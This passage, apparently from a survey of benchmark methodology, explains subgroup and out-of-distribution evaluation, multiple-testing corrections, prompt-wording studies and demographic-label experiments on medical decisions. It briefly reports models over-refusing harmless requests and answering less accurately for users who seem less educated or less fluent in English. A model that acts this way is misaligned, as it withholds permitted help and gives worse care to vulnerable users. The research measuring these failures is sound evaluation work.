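The formula can also be checked by hand. In each of these invented cases, the model's overall accuracy is 70 percent.

| Clusters | Accuracy in each (%) | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| Two of equal size | 70, 70 | 1.00 |
| Two of equal size | 90, 50 | 1.00 |
| Three of equal size | 72, 70, 68 | 0.98 |
| Three of equal size | 90, 70, 50 | 0.98 |
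| Three of equal size | 90, 90, 30 | 0.63 |
| Two, with 90% and 10% of the questions | 70, 70 | 0.47 |

With two equal clusters at 90 and 50 percent, both are 20 points from the average, so they get the same weight and HARMONY is 1 despite the 40-point gap. HARMONY can also stay the same when the spread changes, as in the two rows with 0.98, because b grows in proportion to the spread. With clusters at 90, 90 and 30 percent, the median distance is zero and b falls to its minimum of 2 points. The weak cluster then gets almost no weight, the other two get about half each, and HARMONY is log 2/log 3, or 0.63.

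In the last row, the model is equally good at both kinds of question, so no reweighting could change its score. HARMONY is still the lowest in the table because one cluster is much larger than the other.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that HARMONY should supplement scores for each cluster, not replace them, and that a low value doesn't make a benchmark unusable. The table suggests a stronger caution, that a high value doesn't rule out a weak cluster. The cluster accuracies needed to calculate the index would show directly whether a model has one.

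### Rankings that carry over to new data

If the same models lead on every kind of data, someone who only wants to pick the best one can rely on the average score, even if it overstates how well the models will do.

The best support for this argument comes from research on image classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on test images from the same source as their training data (in-distribution) with their accuracy on images from elsewhere (out-of-distribution). Models generally do worse on out-of-distribution images, but those with higher in-distribution accuracy also tended to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. When the two accuracies were plotted on a suitable scale, the models fell close to a straight line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. The pattern held for photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, and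 across many model designs and amounts of training. The correlation was weaker for some artificially corrupted photographs and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals.

Whether benchmarks rank language models similarly depends on what the benchmarks measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on the 48 that reliably separated the models. Rankings on tests of ability mostly agreed, and a knowledge test often agreed with a reasoning test as closely as two reasoning tests agreed with each other.

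Safety rankings agreed much less. Many of the correlations among tests of bias, or of whether models refuse harmful requests, were close to zero or negative. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests that penalise refusing harmless ones, and averaging such tests would hide this trade-off. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did.

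Two narrower studies found strong agreement. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 embedding models by how well they identified the subjects of texts, and the rankings on two collections of real texts had a correlation of 0.958. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well language models predict the effects of changes at companies. Its ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes whose outcomes were known. But the 95 percent interval ran from 0.50 to 0.92, and leaving out two changes at American banks lowered the correlation to 0.73.

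Disagreement between two tests of the same skill sometimes reflects practice more than ability. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked rather differently on two sets of mathematical problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings agreed much better after every model had practised on the task before the test. Rankings made after practice are more useful to a researcher comparing underlying ability than to a buyer, who will use the model without that practice.

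High correlations are also easier to get when the models differ widely. The open models in the study by Desai and colleagues range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and almost any test of ability will put the largest well above the smallest. But most buyers are choosing between a few models near the top. As with the generalizability coefficient, a high correlation across a wide range of models is weak evidence that the order of those few is reliable. In BenchHub's results, many pairs of models changed order from one subject to another.

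### Exceptions to accuracy on the line

Models that are more accurate on the original data can be less accurate on new data if they learn a clue that is misleading there. For instance, if most boats in the training photographs are on water and most cars are on roads, a model can gain accuracy by using the background. The more it relies on the background, the worse it will do on photographs of boats on trailers. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to reverse the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data.

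Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in practice. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each in many different ways. For a given network, accuracy on slides from the other hospital often fell as accuracy on the original kind rose. Four of five other datasets showed inverse patterns to varying degrees.

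They also suggest that earlier studies missed this because those studies mostly compared different model designs, which often make similar mistakes. The inverse pattern disappeared from their own results when they pooled all ten networks and kept only versions with the same amount of training.

### OODSelect

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked whether accuracy can be on the line for a dataset as a whole but not for a large part of it. Their method, OODSelect, takes hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same data and searches the out-of-distribution images for a subset on which the models that are best on the original data do worst.

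Let s_j be 1 if the subset includes image j and 0 if it doesn't. For a chosen subset size S, the aim is to minimise

corr(accuracy on original data, accuracy on the images with s_j = 1), subject to Σ s_j = S

OODSelect computes the correlation across models. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so it lets each s_j take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values gradually, with a penalty if their sum differs from S.

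| Dataset | Correlation on all images | Selected images | Correlation on selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.86 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.60 |
| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 0.89 | Up to 1,000 of 6,122 | −0.77 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 0.81 | About 8 percent of 3,929 | −0.33 |

The X-ray result is possible, even though the selected images make up 77 percent of the set, because a large gain on the remaining images can outweigh a small loss on the selected ones. Suppose one model scores 70 percent on the selected X-rays and 50 percent on the rest, and a second model scores 68 and 70. The first has an overall score of 0.77 × 70 + 0.23 × 50 = 65.4, and the second has 0.77 × 68 + 0.23 × 70 = 68.5. The second model leads by about 3 points overall despite scoring 2 points lower on the selected X-rays.

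The result is also limited because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. In this invented example, a correlation of −0.60 could mean that the better models lose 20 points on those X-rays or only 1.

With so many subsets to choose from, the search could find images that these models just happened to get wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore chose the images using some of the models and calculated the correlations using others. They also tried taking the two sets of models from different design families, which weakened the correlation but didn't change the conclusions. Random subsets of the same size had strongly positive correlations, like the full set. The images that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so the selected images aren't just the hardest ones.

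These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of the particular models, but they don't show that it would hold for new X-rays, because the selection and the final test used the same images. OODSelect produces a list of images, and unlike DOMINO, it has no rule for deciding whether a new image belongs to the group.

The natural way to get such a rule is to describe what the selected images have in common, but the results for this are weaker. Among the X-rays, 68 percent of the selected images showed conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, only slightly more than the 61 percent in the full set. For the photographs, the team had AI models propose descriptions, and one suggestion for a set of photographs of ordinary objects was "x-ray or radiographic". Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions weren't reliable, and argue that some of the clues models use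 may be impossible to put into words.

The inverse pattern also disappeared for vision-language models, which hadn't been trained specifically for these tasks. Their correlation on the selected X-rays was 0.94. A subset on which one population of models fails can therefore be unremarkable for another. This doesn't show that the vision-language models are robust, because both kinds of X-ray may have been equally new to them, or equally familiar from training. OODSelect is good evidence that a high overall correlation can hide a large exception, but weaker evidence that today's general-purpose models have the same exceptions.

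### Weak groups that are only chance

A search through many groups is likely to turn up some that look weak by luck. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of 1,000 questions right, its errors are random, and an evaluator sorts the questions into 50 groups of 20. The chance that a given group scores 60 percent or less is about 3 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does is about 80 percent. The evaluator could easily report a 20-point weakness that doesn't exist. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* notes that, more generally, 20 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level have an over 64 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

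The simplest protection is to search on one half of the data and test on the other. If the weak group was an accident, its expected score on new questions is back at 80 percent. *SubROC* (2025) searches one half of a dataset for weak subgroups. To compare against chance, it then draws 1,000 random subsets of the other half, each matching the subgroup under test in size and mix of positive and negative cases. The subgroup counts as weak only if its score is unusual among those subsets.

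An evaluator who tests several groups still has to correct for the number of tests. The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by that number. Bissoto and colleagues applied it to the 15 groups they discovered, and 11 still differed significantly in accuracy from the rest of the images. A milder approach limits the false discovery rate, which *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) defines as the expected proportion of false positives among the reported findings.

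*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to subgroups. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each of m groups, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and compares the k-th smallest with a limit of 0.05 × k/m. The evaluator then flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. With five groups and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.20 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three groups count as weak. Bonferroni would apply the limit of 0.01 to all five and flag only the first.

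Controlling for error can greatly reduce false discoveries. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) compared methods of searching for unknown behaviours in models. Averaged over three tasks, the false discovery rate was 1 percent for the method with error control and between 51 and 67 percent for three methods without it. The controlled method also found more real behaviours on average (5.9, compared with at most 3.7 for the others), but it found the fewest on one task.

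Strict corrections are most likely to miss weak groups when the groups are small. With 50 groups of 20 questions, a Bonferroni correction would flag a group only if the model got 9 or fewer right, so it would usually miss a group with a true accuracy of 60 percent. It is often better to use the search only to pick out a few possible weak groups, and then collect more cases from each.

Fresh data can't correct every mistake, though. The group of X-rays that the program called positive would look weak on any number of new images, because the evaluator would again be using the program's answers to select them. An evaluator can avoid this by describing the group without using the model's answers and having someone label new cases from the description alone. The radiologist who suspected chest drains did something close to this by labelling the test images for drains and measuring the two groups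 separately.

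## Changing the wording of the same questions

Finding a group of cases on which a model does poorly doesn't explain why it fails, because those cases usually differ from the rest in several ways. X-rays that show a pacemaker, for example, also tend to come from older patients. With a language model, an evaluator can test one feature at a time by changing it and asking the question again. Such a change is called a perturbation if it should leave the correct answer the same.

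An evaluator who rewords a set of questions can compare the results item by item. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in their original wording and again in a new one. It gets 60 questions right only in the original wording and 40 right only in the new one. Its score falls by (60 − 40)/1,000, or 2 points, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40)/1,000, or 1 point. But the outcome changed on 100 questions, a tenth of the set.

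Randomness in a model's answers can change outcomes even when the wording stays the same. If rewording the questions changes 100 outcomes and asking the original questions twice changes 60, the new wording accounts for only about 40 of the 100. An evaluator who asks each version once can't make this correction.

### Which changes preserve the task

The table shows three changes to an invented school mathematics question.

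| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 29 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 19 |
| Paraphrase | A baker has 6 trays with 8 rolls on each. After selling 29 rolls, how many does the baker still have? | 19 |
| New format | The original text, in quotation marks and followed by a blank line | 19 |
| New numbers | A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 73 |

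The new format clearly preserves the task. A paraphrase can too, but someone has to check each one, and the check can fail. Jo and Wilson print samples of the rewordings they used. One original question asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare". The rewording offers "bear" and "wear", which both rhyme with it, though this may only be a misprint. Another original introduces an invalid argument as "a perfectly valid argument" and asks whether it is valid. The rewording leaves out the misleading introduction, which probably makes the question easier.

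The new numbers change the correct answer, so this version isn't strictly a perturbation. The steps are the same, but the arithmetic is harder, so a model could fail the new version just because it multiplies badly.

### Early studies and GSM-Symbolic

Early research on chat models found that prompt wording had very large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model that scored 9 percent with its worst prompt.

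*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the best-known study of changed numbers, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. It tested 25 models, which consistently did worse on the variants, and interpreted this as evidence that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models. They used a mixed model in which each original question and its variants share a difficulty level. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

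They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although the 2024 paper had reported no significant increase in the range. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. For the baker question, the total is 3.1 in the original and 4.2 in the version with new numbers. After they adjusted for this total, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Larger numbers had no significant effect when the models wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic themselves.

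This casts more doubt on the original conclusion than on the original measurements. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of two or three points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. But the agreement among 25 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easy numbers, every model would do worse on the variants. This could also explain the result in *MathRobust-LV* (2025), which reports that a set of newer models all did worse on GSM-Symbolic.

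Later models seem to handle most such changes better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven types of changes, at increasing strength, to the same 100 questions. New formats and rewordings largely didn't affect the stronger models, and only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed when the researchers added distracting context. By contrast, adding one clause cut accuracy by up to 65 percent in the 2024 study.

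### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied a wide range of perturbations to eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and GSM8K. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. The perturbations were of four kinds:

- Word-level changes, such as typing errors, missing short words and extra spaces.
- Padding, which puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt.
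- Added material, such as a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o.

An AI judge checked samples of every kind of change, and three experts also checked the changes most likely to alter the meaning. In 99.8 percent of the judged cases, the new version kept all the information needed to answer.

The table gives results for five of the models on the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the drop in accuracy from the original, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of that kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

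| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are the worst results in each group, so a typical change lowers scores less. Even so, word-level errors lower every model's score by several points. Paraphrases lower most models' scores by about a point or less, with GPT-5 as the exception. Romanou and colleagues point out that an AI-written paraphrase may be easier for a model than the varied ways people write, so the last column could understate the effect of human rewording.

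A single change to the prompts altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. The correlation between the old and new rankings was lowest, at 0.63 to 0.67, when the researchers padded prompts with quotation marks or line breaks and included no worked examples. It was 0.87 to 0.91 when they added extra spaces around punctuation or split words.

The 63 percent includes any change in order, however small. If two adjacent models in a ranking of six swap places, the correlation is still 0.94. The correlation falls to 0.66 if the top model drops to fourth and the next three each move up a place, which would matter to someone choosing a model. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the changes in order may be due to chance.

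They also split the variance in whether individual answers were right or wrong into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. Variance between versions made up roughly half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It includes any randomness in the answers, so these shares are upper limits on the effect of the perturbations.

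Messing's figure of 2.7 percent for wording on MMLU is much lower because it describes the variance of the average score, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on 1,000 questions, so its answers have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If half of this variance comes from wording, and wording affects each question independently, the average score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of √(0.105/1,000), or about 1 percentage point. Typing errors don't cancel out like this because they mostly lower scores.

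### Rewording whole benchmarks

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They then tested 34 models, nearly all of them open-weight. Across the original and five paraphrases, the models gave more than one answer to an average of 15 to 30 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

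To see how this affected scores, the researchers drew 1,000 random mixtures of the wordings. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on the mixtures, and one did worse. This is good evidence of the effect's direction but not its size. Each mixture contains thousands of questions, so a model's average score varies little between mixtures, and even a small drop would put the model among the 28.

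The rankings hardly changed when the questions were reworded. Lunardi and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so fewer than 5 percent of the pairs of models swapped places. As with other high correlations, this was partly because the models' scores varied so widely. The best model averaged 87 percent and the worst 24 percent, about what guessing would give.

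HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, is a doubtful test of rewording. A model must choose the best continuation of an unfinished passage, but GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete any sentence fragment naturally. The correct continuation may no longer fit once the passage has been completed.

Consistent answers are also not always a good sign. A model that always picks the first option is perfectly consistent but gets only about a quarter of the questions right. The more accurate models were more consistent among the larger models but less consistent among the smaller ones, where the correlation between accuracy and consistency was −0.51.

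Models may do better on the original wording because they saw it in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gives this explanation for its finding that surface changes to MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 points, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. Memorisation could explain the larger drops, but legal and ethical questions also often depend on exact wording, so a slightly careless change could make them harder or alter the answer.

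Jo and Wilson used fewer and smaller models but more versions of each question. They tested seven open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on eight tasks, such as finding rhymes and recognising sarcasm. They used 20 versions of each question, varying the instructions and, where relevant, the order of the options.

Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the 20 versions by up to 15 points, and the direction depended on the model. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than its average over the versions, while a Qwen and a Gemma model scored higher. On a task about judging causes, the original wording ranked a smaller Qwen model above a larger one and a smaller Gemma model above a larger one. Averaging over the versions reversed both rankings.

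These rankings were probably less stable than those of Lunardi and colleagues because the models were closer in ability and the question sets were much smaller. The task about causes has only 146 questions. Changing the instructions may also have a larger effect than changing the wording of a question, because the same instructions apply to every question.

Results for single questions varied even more, by an average of 10 to 50 points around each question's mean. But the researchers appear to have asked each version only once, with a setting that makes answers fairly random. A model with a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly in every wording would also show a spread of 50 points, so this figure doesn't show how much of the variation came from wording and how much from chance.

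### How much comes from the marking

A correct answer can be marked wrong because of its form, as happened with the rewritten DROP answers. If one wording leads to such answers more often than another, changing the wording also changes the score.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they first used log-likelihood scoring, a common method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. They then let the models write answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each one matched the correct answer in meaning.

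Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with a standard deviation that small can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so the true figure is probably 1.7.

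Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, suggest why scores based on probabilities are unstable. They found that the template usually has more influence than the question on the raw numbers used to calculate a model's probabilities.

The table shows how well the rankings of the four open-weight models agreed across templates. For the last column, people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

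| Benchmark | Rank correlation, log-likelihood | Rank correlation, AI judge | Questions with the same result in all 12 templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52 |

On ARC-Challenge, the marking method explains nearly all of the instability. On GPQA-Diamond, the rankings were still unstable when the judge marked the answers, and for almost half of the questions, the template changed whether the model was right. The researchers set the models to always choose the most probable output, so randomness can't explain this. Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity is largely an artefact of marking. This conclusion fits the average scores well, but their human check shows that many individual answers still depend on the template.

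An AI judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

This criticism applies more to Brittlebench than to the study by Lunardi and colleagues. In Brittlebench, the models had to reply with the letter of an option, and padding could easily disturb the form of a small model's reply. Padding also caused the largest changes in ranking, so those results most need to be marked again with a judge. Lunardi and colleagues changed only the question and kept the instructions and options the same. Their models therefore had less reason to answer in a different form, and marking is less likely to explain their results.

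Small samples can also exaggerate the effect of wording. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 prompts on random samples of 50 to 200 questions. When they tested one Mistral model on five samples of 200 MMLU questions, a different prompt ranked first on each sample.

Reporting the gap between the best and worst prompts magnifies the effect of chance. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, but chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points. The best and worst scores will then differ by about 7.5 points on average. Chance variation of this size can't explain the 45-point gap in Llama-2, but it could explain many of the smaller gaps that researchers report.

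### Requiring every answer to be right

An average score can stay stable while individual answers change, and for some uses the individual answers matter more. A company that automates its invoices needs each one processed correctly every time, however the supplier words it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of reliability with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. The benchmark therefore tests more than changes in wording, and some variants have different correct answers.

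The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, those five models averaged 85.8 percent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent.

Part of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model has a probability p of getting each answer right, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets m answers right in a row is

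P(all m right) = p^m

With p = 0.97, the chance of getting every answer right is 0.97⁴, or 89 percent, for one try at each of four variants, and 0.97¹⁶, or 61 percent, for four tries at each. A person who made a random slip on one question in a hundred would get all 16 right 0.99¹⁶, or 85 percent, of the time. A score that requires every answer to be right is not comparable with an ordinary average, and it falls further with each added variant or repetition.

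If the requirement covers all 16 answers, a score of 86 percent is far above the 61 percent that independent errors would give, so the models' errors must be concentrated in a few families. Suppose that in 14 percent of families, a model gets one of the four questions wrong 86 percent of the time and makes no other errors. Its average error rate is then 3 percent (0.14 × 0.25 × 0.86), and it gets everything right in about 86 percent of families.

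The researchers' choice of questions also lowers the scores. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so models are probably more reliable on ordinary easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so most of the remaining failures have more to do with reading images than with understanding reworded text.

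### Wording sensitivity in 2026 models

Careful paraphrasing now seems to have little effect on the average scores of most leading models when each question has one right answer and graders accept it in any form. In Brittlebench, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points, which supports this, although GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost much more. Nobody seems to have published an equally broad test of wording alone on the newest flagship models.

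*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, also found that rewording prompts caused no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour it measured across four recent models. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and two other models rejected any rewrite that changed the meaning or the constraints, which left 262. This filtering makes the study a fair test of careful rewording, but many people word their prompts less carefully.

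Typing errors still do more damage. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 in thinking mode, where it reasons before answering, lost an average of 14.7 points when the researchers added keyboard errors. This was the largest loss among the leading set-ups they tested, even though the thinking and standard modes were almost equally accurate on clean text. The samples had only 100 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a loss that large is unlikely to be chance.

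Reasoning doesn't consistently make models less sensitive to wording. In Brittlebench, three word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.8 points without reasoning and still by 2.4 points with it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's performance against an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more stable when the instruction was reworded, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's less stable.

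The evidence on model size is also mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open-weight models and found that larger ones were generally less sensitive to small prompt changes. It measured how parts of the prompt combine to affect the output. These combined effects can change even when the answer doesn't. In the robot study, however, larger models in the same family tended to be more sensitive.

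Wording can matter most when a task has no single right answer. *AlienBench* (2026) has models invent a life form from another planet and scores how far it departs from life on Earth. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.26 with the original prompt and between 3.80 and 6.57 with five rewordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 3.20 with the original and between 3.80 and 5.40 with the rewordings. Both scored highest with the prompt to picture an "organism".

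These rewordings may change the task somewhat, since "organism" could suggest stranger creatures than the "living being" in another version, and a person might also respond differently to the two. The models' rankings agreed more than chance would predict in most comparisons between wordings, but one model's results could differ more between two prompts than two models' results differed on the same prompt.

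## Changing who is asking or who is described

Besides rewording a question, an evaluator can change who is asking it or whom it describes, such as the patient in a medical case. As with rewording, keeping the rest of the text the same isolates the effect of the change, which a breakdown of scores by subgroup can't do.

The usual measure compares each case with itself:

Effect of a label = (1/n) Σ (y_i,label − y_i,none)

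Here n is the number of cases. For a decision such as whether to order a scan, y_i,label is 1 if the model orders one for patient i when the text includes the label, and 0 if it doesn't. The model's decision on the same text without the label is y_i,none. Some patients are sicker than others, but this affects both terms equally and cancels out.

### Labels on emergency patients

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes the largest experiment of this kind, which researchers at the New York hospital group published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Nine language models made decisions about 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with identical clinical details, and gave more than 1.7 million answers.

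*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller preprint, used the same method with 500 cases and 23 labels, such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". The models answered four multiple-choice questions about each patient: whether the case was urgent, which tests to order, where to treat the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

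The effect of the labels depended heavily on the question. On urgency, only two of the nine models showed significant differences. With all models combined, labels such as Black, unhoused and transgender raised the share of urgent ratings by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. On mental health assessments, all nine models showed significant differences, some of them very large. High-income patients also got more advanced tests, and low-income patients got fewer.

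The preprint used the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. Its 23 labels, four questions and nine models allow 828 comparisons with the unlabelled cases, and about 41 would pass that threshold by chance even if no label had any effect. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) reports in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that the published study corrected for multiple tests and its main differences remained. The best-known difference is that models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as clinically indicated.

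That figure may include more than the effect of the label. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the researchers compared the models' answers both with a baseline from physicians and with each model's own answers to the unlabelled cases. A model that refers too many patients of every kind would differ from the physicians' baseline even if the labels had no effect on its answers, so only the comparison with its own unlabelled answers isolates the label's effect.

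### Bowel complaints and triage levels

Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, applied the same design to 100 digestive complaints, with 33 labels and ten models. Mental health referrals again showed the largest differences. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for unlabelled patients, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. All three differences remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

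These effects are much smaller than a sixfold increase. If models refer 20 percent of unlabelled patients, an odds ratio of 1.63 means they refer 29 percent of labelled ones. A sixfold increase from 10 to 60 percent would be an odds ratio of 13.5. But the figures pool all ten models, and Levartovsky and colleagues did not examine differences between them, so a large effect in one or two models could look like a moderate effect in all ten.

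In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) took real records from 205 emergency patients and gave each patient 12 profiles, combining two sexes with six racial groups. They then asked seven models for a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, so it gave the women substantially higher priority for the same symptoms.

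Lee and colleagues' results don't support their statement that white men were consistently the least prioritised group across all the models. White men came last with Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, and tied for last with Asian men with Claude 3 Sonnet. Other groups came last with the remaining four models, two of which (Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini) showed no significant differences by sex or race after a Bonferroni correction.

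A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter much. Llama 3.1's averages for the 12 profiles differed by at most 0.06 of a triage level, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o mini, yet both models had statistically significant differences by race. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to reason step by step, its largest difference shrank to about 0.2.

### Newer models

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the emergency test on GPT-5 and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100 percent of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with the 41 to 73 percent they report for comparable groups with GPT-4o. However, the 2024 preprint reported 40.6 and 73.3 percent for two groups with GPT-4o as increases over the unlabelled cases. If these are the same numbers, the comparison mixes a rate with a change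 in a rate.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* (2026) has a clearer baseline. It applied the test to OpenEvidence, a medical assistant that draws on published research and that tens of thousands of American doctors use daily. OpenEvidence recommended mental health screening for 9 percent of the unlabelled patients, 47 percent of Black transgender women and 78 to 87 percent of unhoused patients. Its decisions about urgency, tests and treatment stayed consistent across groups, perhaps because established clinical rules cover them more fully. Averaging all four decisions would reduce a 70-point difference in one of them to less than 18 points.

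Newer models seem to treat patient groups more equally when a medical question has one correct answer. In *FairMedQA* (2025), the accuracy gap between patient groups was 3 points for GPT-5 and more than 19 for the most biased model. The gap was 8 points smaller for GPT-5 mini than for GPT-4.1 mini. So a model can be about equally accurate for every group on exam questions and still treat the groups very differently when a decision requires judgement.

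### Biographies of users

The experiments described so far change the patient, whereas Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) changed the user in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put short user biographies in front of questions from TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. One biography describes a Harvard-educated neuroscientist from Boston, and another describes Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, writes broken English and repairs old cars. On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for users who seemed less educated or less fluent in English.

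Alexei differs from the neuroscientist in many ways, so the researchers also wrote four biographies that differed only in education and country. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly.

| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
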